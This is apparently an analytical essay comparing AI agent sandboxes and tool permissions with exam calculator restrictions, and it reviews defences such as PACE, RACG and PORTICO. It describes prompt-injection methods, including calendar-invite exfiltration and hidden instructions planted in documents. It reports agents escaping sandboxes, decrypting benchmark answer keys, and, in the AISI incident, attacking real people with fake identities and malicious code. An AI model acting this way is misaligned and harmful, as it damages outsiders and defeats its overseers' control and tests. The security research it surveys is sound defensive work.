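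Codex includes a command that runs any program inside its local sandbox. Security staff can use it to try to open a connection and see the attempt fail. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, also uses it to confine a tool server. Exam calculators have no comparable way to run such a test, and schools mostly can't read the code behind exam mode. Auditors can also read the code that sets up the Codex and Claude Code sandboxes, although they must still trust the operating system.

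Outsiders can only test an AI product from a distance when it runs on the company's own servers. Someone who runs a website could ask ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode to open a page there, then see whether a request arrives. If none does, the result covers only that attempt, but such testing is still useful. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Check Point had found a way for a malicious prompt to make ChatGPT leak messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge. OpenAI had fixed the fault on 20 February, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Before Check Point's finding, customers had no independent reason to suspect that the isolation was incomplete.

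Strong isolation can make auditing harder. Companies that tried Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't see what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the security software. Administrators can now collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. An invigilator can check an exam calculator's light without opening the calculator, and a sealed virtual machine needs a similar signal that its owner can trust.

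Customers can also set up the sandbox themselves. In November 2026, Willison released three prototype tools that make the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi run every command in a separate Linux sandbox, which can reach only the folders and network hosts that the user allows (*External sandboxes for coding agents*, 2026). The customer then doesn't have to rely on the agent's maker to confine those commands, much as a school that lends out its own calculators doesn't have to trust the ones candidates bring. The customer still has to know what each permitted host lets an agent do.

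## Where general-purpose tool use breaks the analogy

People who give agents general-purpose tools have to consider what those tools connect to and what an agent might do with them over several days, which exam boards rarely have to consider when they approve a calculator. These differences matter most for premise 5, that developers can restrict AI tools the way exam boards restrict calculators.

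### Listing what is allowed

An exam board can list a calculator's permitted functions because it knows what the exam is testing, but someone who asks an agent to "deal with my email this morning" has no such list of permitted actions.

The rule "Never email anyone outside the company" would stop an agent from answering customers. "Email only people who wrote first" would let it answer customers, but also any attacker who wrote first. "Email only existing customers" would stop it from answering new customers and still wouldn't limit what the emails contain. Each rule is precise enough to write in a policy language such as Cedar, and a solver could prove properties of it. But an agent could obey any of these rules and still handle email badly.

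Agents also find options that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic reports that Claude models have searched a project's past versions for the answers to a coding test, and have worked out which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key. The company expects more skilled models to make fewer obvious mistakes but find more of these unexpected options.

Until recently, the work needed to write proofs was an equally serious obstacle. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the new model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it so that a computer can check every step. Andrew Wiles's original paper is more than a hundred pages long. Although this result is in mathematics, proofs about software also consist largely of long, detailed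 arguments that a computer can check.

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Its proof is long, but the statement is short enough that a reader can fairly easily confirm that the computer checked the right one. Software specifications are usually longer and easier to get wrong.

A programmer who wants a function that sorts exam marks might specify that no mark in the result is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove in seconds that it does. The programmer also has to require that the result contain the same marks as the original list, each the same number of times. Programmers know that sorting needs both conditions, but nobody has a complete set of conditions for dealing with email.

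When proofs are easier to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck for open-ended tasks. A bad specification could also become more dangerous, because a developer may trust a program more if it comes with a proof.

However, a developer can specify one thing that must never happen, such as a program in the sandbox opening a network connection, instead of specifying the whole task. That rule is short and applies to every task, so nobody has to predict what users will ask for. OpenAI did something similar with Codex when it couldn't list the programs a coding agent would need. Making proofs easier to produce should help most with rules like this, which are simple but need long software to enforce them.

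### Tools that are safe only on their own

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, argues that the only protection from the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way out is to remove one of the three. Two tools can be enough to supply them all:

| Tools | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Create calendar events | No | No | Yes, through invitations |
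| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the agent has only the inbox tool, a stranger's email can distort its summary of the day's messages but can't make it send those messages anywhere. If it has only the calendar tool, it sees only what its user typed. If it has both, a stranger's email can include instructions to create a meeting, invite an outside address and put a confidential message in the description. The calendar service then delivers the message. Both tools work as designed, and a reviewer might approve the calendar tool without noticing that it can send text to strangers.

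Calculators can have dangerous combinations too. Stored notes and an infrared port would together let one AP candidate pass notes to another.

Reviewers can label each tool with the parts of the trifecta it supplies instead of studying every combination. Ten tools can form 1,023 different sets, but labeling the tools takes 30 yes-or-no decisions, three for each tool. Software can then combine the labels for any set and refuse a set that has all three parts.

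This test depends on accurate labels and covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files may do serious damage even if it can't send data out. Other systems rate each tool separately. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) rate tools as low, medium or high risk, and acknowledge that these ratings miss tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

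Some jobs pose a harder problem because they need all three parts of the trifecta. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages, read text from strangers and send replies. A developer can still limit who receives the replies or have a person approve them, but the assistant can't do its job without all three parts.

### Tools that change after approval

When the Dutch exams board approves a firmware version, the calculator keeps that version throughout the exam because the manufacturer has no link through which to change the firmware. Developers can get similar assurance for a tool on their own computer by reading its code and keeping the version they read. But a remote tool runs on somebody else's server, and its owner can change it at any time after a customer approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory, advises customers to treat all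 others as untrusted, and suggests trying those on fake data first.

A tool that never changes can still return new content. A connector that fetches files from GitHub may pass every security check and work correctly, yet fetch a README that contains a prompt injection. Exam boards don't face this problem when they approve a calculator, because its results depend only on its software, its memory and what the candidate enters.

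Sometimes a tool includes written instructions as well as code. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email package in which the code sends whatever message the model composes and the instructions tell the model how to compose it. In the safe version, the model fills in a fixed template, while in the harmful version it copies a password into the message. A reviewer who examined only the code would find no difference between them.

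Li and colleagues proved a general result about such cases. If a reviewer has the same evidence for a safe version and a leaking one, it has to make the same decision about both, so exempting the safe version from later checks would also exempt the leaking one. A sound reviewer must therefore keep checking both while they are in use. The result doesn't apply if the reviewer has evidence that distinguishes the versions. In the email example, reading the instructions would be enough to tell them apart, unless the attacker had worded them so that the reviewer missed their meaning.

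The missing evidence becomes available just before a tool call runs, when software can check the finished message, which sources the agent has read and what the user asked for. PACE, the system that Li and colleagues built, checks each call at this point. It bases the agent's permissions only on the user's request, so text from the model or a web page can't add any.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three model families. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. The agents' scores on ordinary work fell by at most three points. But the version they tested can restore some calls that one of its checks has blocked, so it lacks the full formal guarantee of a stricter version that they describe but did not test. PACE's search for copied secrets can also miss those that the model has paraphrased, translated or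 split up.

An agent's memory creates a similar problem over a longer period. If an injection gets into the notes an agent keeps between sessions, the agent rereads it at the start of each one. The owner could clear these notes, as proctors in Philadelphia clear calculators, but the agent would lose what it had learned about the owner's work.

### The skill and persistence of the user

A candidate may spend months preparing to cheat, but has only a few hours in the exam room, with one calculator and an invigilator nearby. An agent can keep trying different approaches for days, and its developer can run many copies at once. The extra attempts matter most when a restriction has a fault, because they give the agent more chances to find it.

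Anthropic tests this with Siren, an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish each task. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misuse what they find far less often than earlier models did.

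In what is probably the same evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

That is a large improvement in the models' behaviour, but not in the sandbox, which had holes by design. Small rates also add up across many agents. If 100 agents each faced one of these scenarios and had an independent 3.1% chance of using something from outside, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. Ordinary work should tempt agents much less often than these scenarios, which were built for that purpose.

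The low rates may also partly reflect models that suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate set of Anthropic audits, in which a suspicion of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5 transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much these suspicions change the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

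O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tried to discourage models from reaching outside the sandbox. They described the sandbox and its rules to the model, had software check its actions, and gave it a tool for reporting weaknesses. These measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. They help when a sandbox has an unknown fault, but they don't repair it.

### A test with internet access on

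The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found out in July 2026 what can happen when agents have more capability than their task needs. It was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left internet access on so agents could download software.

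In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

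AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox. Willison found the lack of any network sandbox more surprising than the attacks. The internet also connected agents that were supposed to work separately. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Exam candidates with a shared noticeboard could do the same.

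AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample when it resumed its work. When the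 summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm. Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

Questioning these models beforehand would therefore have given misleading reassurance. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. Its cyber tests no longer include open internet access by default, and staff now have to justify it.

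Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different problem. In four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

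This was a failure of premise 3, that a third party can check whether a capability is absent. The restriction existed only in the prompt, and trying to connect once from inside the test environment would probably have exposed the mistake. An invigilator who accepted a candidate's word that exam mode was on would make a similar error.

In the AISI and Anthropic incidents, the agents had internet access, by design in one case and by mistake in the other, so neither incident shows that a skilled agent can get around the absence of a capability. Skill matters when a restriction depends on software that may have faults. A calculator without a radio doesn't need retesting when students get better at mathematics, but a sandbox that has resisted attack for a year may still fail against a more skilled model, so developers have to repeat their tests as models improve.

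### Harm through the answer

Candidates copy numbers from a calculator into an answer book. If a number is wrong they may lose marks, but nobody uses their answers outside the exam. People do install code that agents write and follow agents' advice, so a harmful answer can cause damage after it leaves the sandbox.

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare quotes from three suppliers. The agent can read the three documents and write an answer, but has no network access or other tools. One supplier's quote contains a hidden instruction to describe the other two suppliers as unreliable. The agent recommends that supplier, and the company signs a contract with it. No private data has left the sandbox, and a log would show only three permitted reads and an answer.

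The people who receive an agent's output are sometimes the last protection. In the AISI incident, a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

If the recipient is another agent, it may be less careful than a person. Anthropic warns that an agent may trust a report from one of its own sub-agents more than it would trust a web page. The agent could therefore trust hostile text from a web page more when that text arrives in a sub-agent's report.

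The best protection is to check the output without relying on the agent that produced it. This is easy for some outputs. If an agent says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, however the agent found them. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whoever wrote it. So people can sometimes verify an answer even when it comes from a general-purpose system with no useful restrictions.

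Code is harder to check. Tests run in a fresh sandbox, like SplitBench's, can miss faults, and a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which may be wrong. No program can check whether a supplier is the right choice, so the company has to judge the recommendation, preferably after reading the quotes.

### What work is lost

Exam boards often restrict calculators to make the work harder, but an AI developer usually wants an agent to do as much as possible, so each missing tool makes the agent less useful.

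In its chat app, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, little can go wrong there, but Claude also has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's own files. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, similarly said in a post that Willison quotes that Lockdown Mode sacrifices some usefulness, which he considers worthwhile for people at higher risk. The loss of usefulness can be very large, as with LeanGuard's read-only policy, under which agents completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

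Restrictions can also make an agent more useful overall. Anthropic points out that a company can use an agent that can only read a database in many more places than one that can also change live data.

Developers can limit the downside by granting each tool only when the task needs it. Iyer and Babu's system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, uses a written description of what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Software looks for a chain of tools that leads to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next one. If the user wants a summary of an email, the agent never sees the tool for sending email. If the user wants to send a reply, the agent sees that tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

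Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools. Instead of a model, they used a simple program that obeyed any injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible.

| Tools the agent can see | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Those whose inputs are available | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
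| The next one needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| RACG, low penalty for risk | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| RACG, default penalty | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The low penalty made RACG less useful. RACG scores each chain as its number of steps plus a penalty λ times its total risk, and picks the chain with the lowest score. Suppose one high-risk step, which has a risk of 4, would reach the goal, and so would four low-risk steps. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the longer route scores 4. RACG picks the shortcut, then withholds the tool because nobody has authorised it, and the task fails. With the default λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9, so RACG takes the longer route and finishes the task.

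Seven real models showed the same pattern on the 80 tasks designed to test safety. When the filter ignored risk, 25% of attacks led to a high-risk call. With RACG, none did, although the models processed about 17% more text per task.

These results are better evidence about security than about how much useful work is lost by restricting tools. The tasks were easy enough that the simple program completed all of them even with every tool visible, and each had a known chain of tools. RACG also fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation, and it doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once the agent has it.

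PORTICO, a system for coding agents, withdraws permissions as well as granting them. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the task's written contract, which lists that file as available on request. Once the agent has edited the file and the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws access. If the agent asks for an unrelated file of notes, PORTICO refuses. AP calculus exams change permissions similarly, allowing calculators in only some parts.

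Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Agents completed their tasks equally well with both. After the permissions should have ended, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse them, and the other system allowed all 10. The sample is small, but the design implies this result. Access on request also let agents finish legitimate work that a fixed, narrow set of permissions had blocked.

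PORTICO's guarantees hold only relative to the contract, in which somebody has to state beforehand which files the agent may ask for and what event ends its access. That is feasible for a known repair such as the timeout setting. But if the task is to find out why a website is slow, nobody can list the relevant files in advance, because finding them is most of the work.
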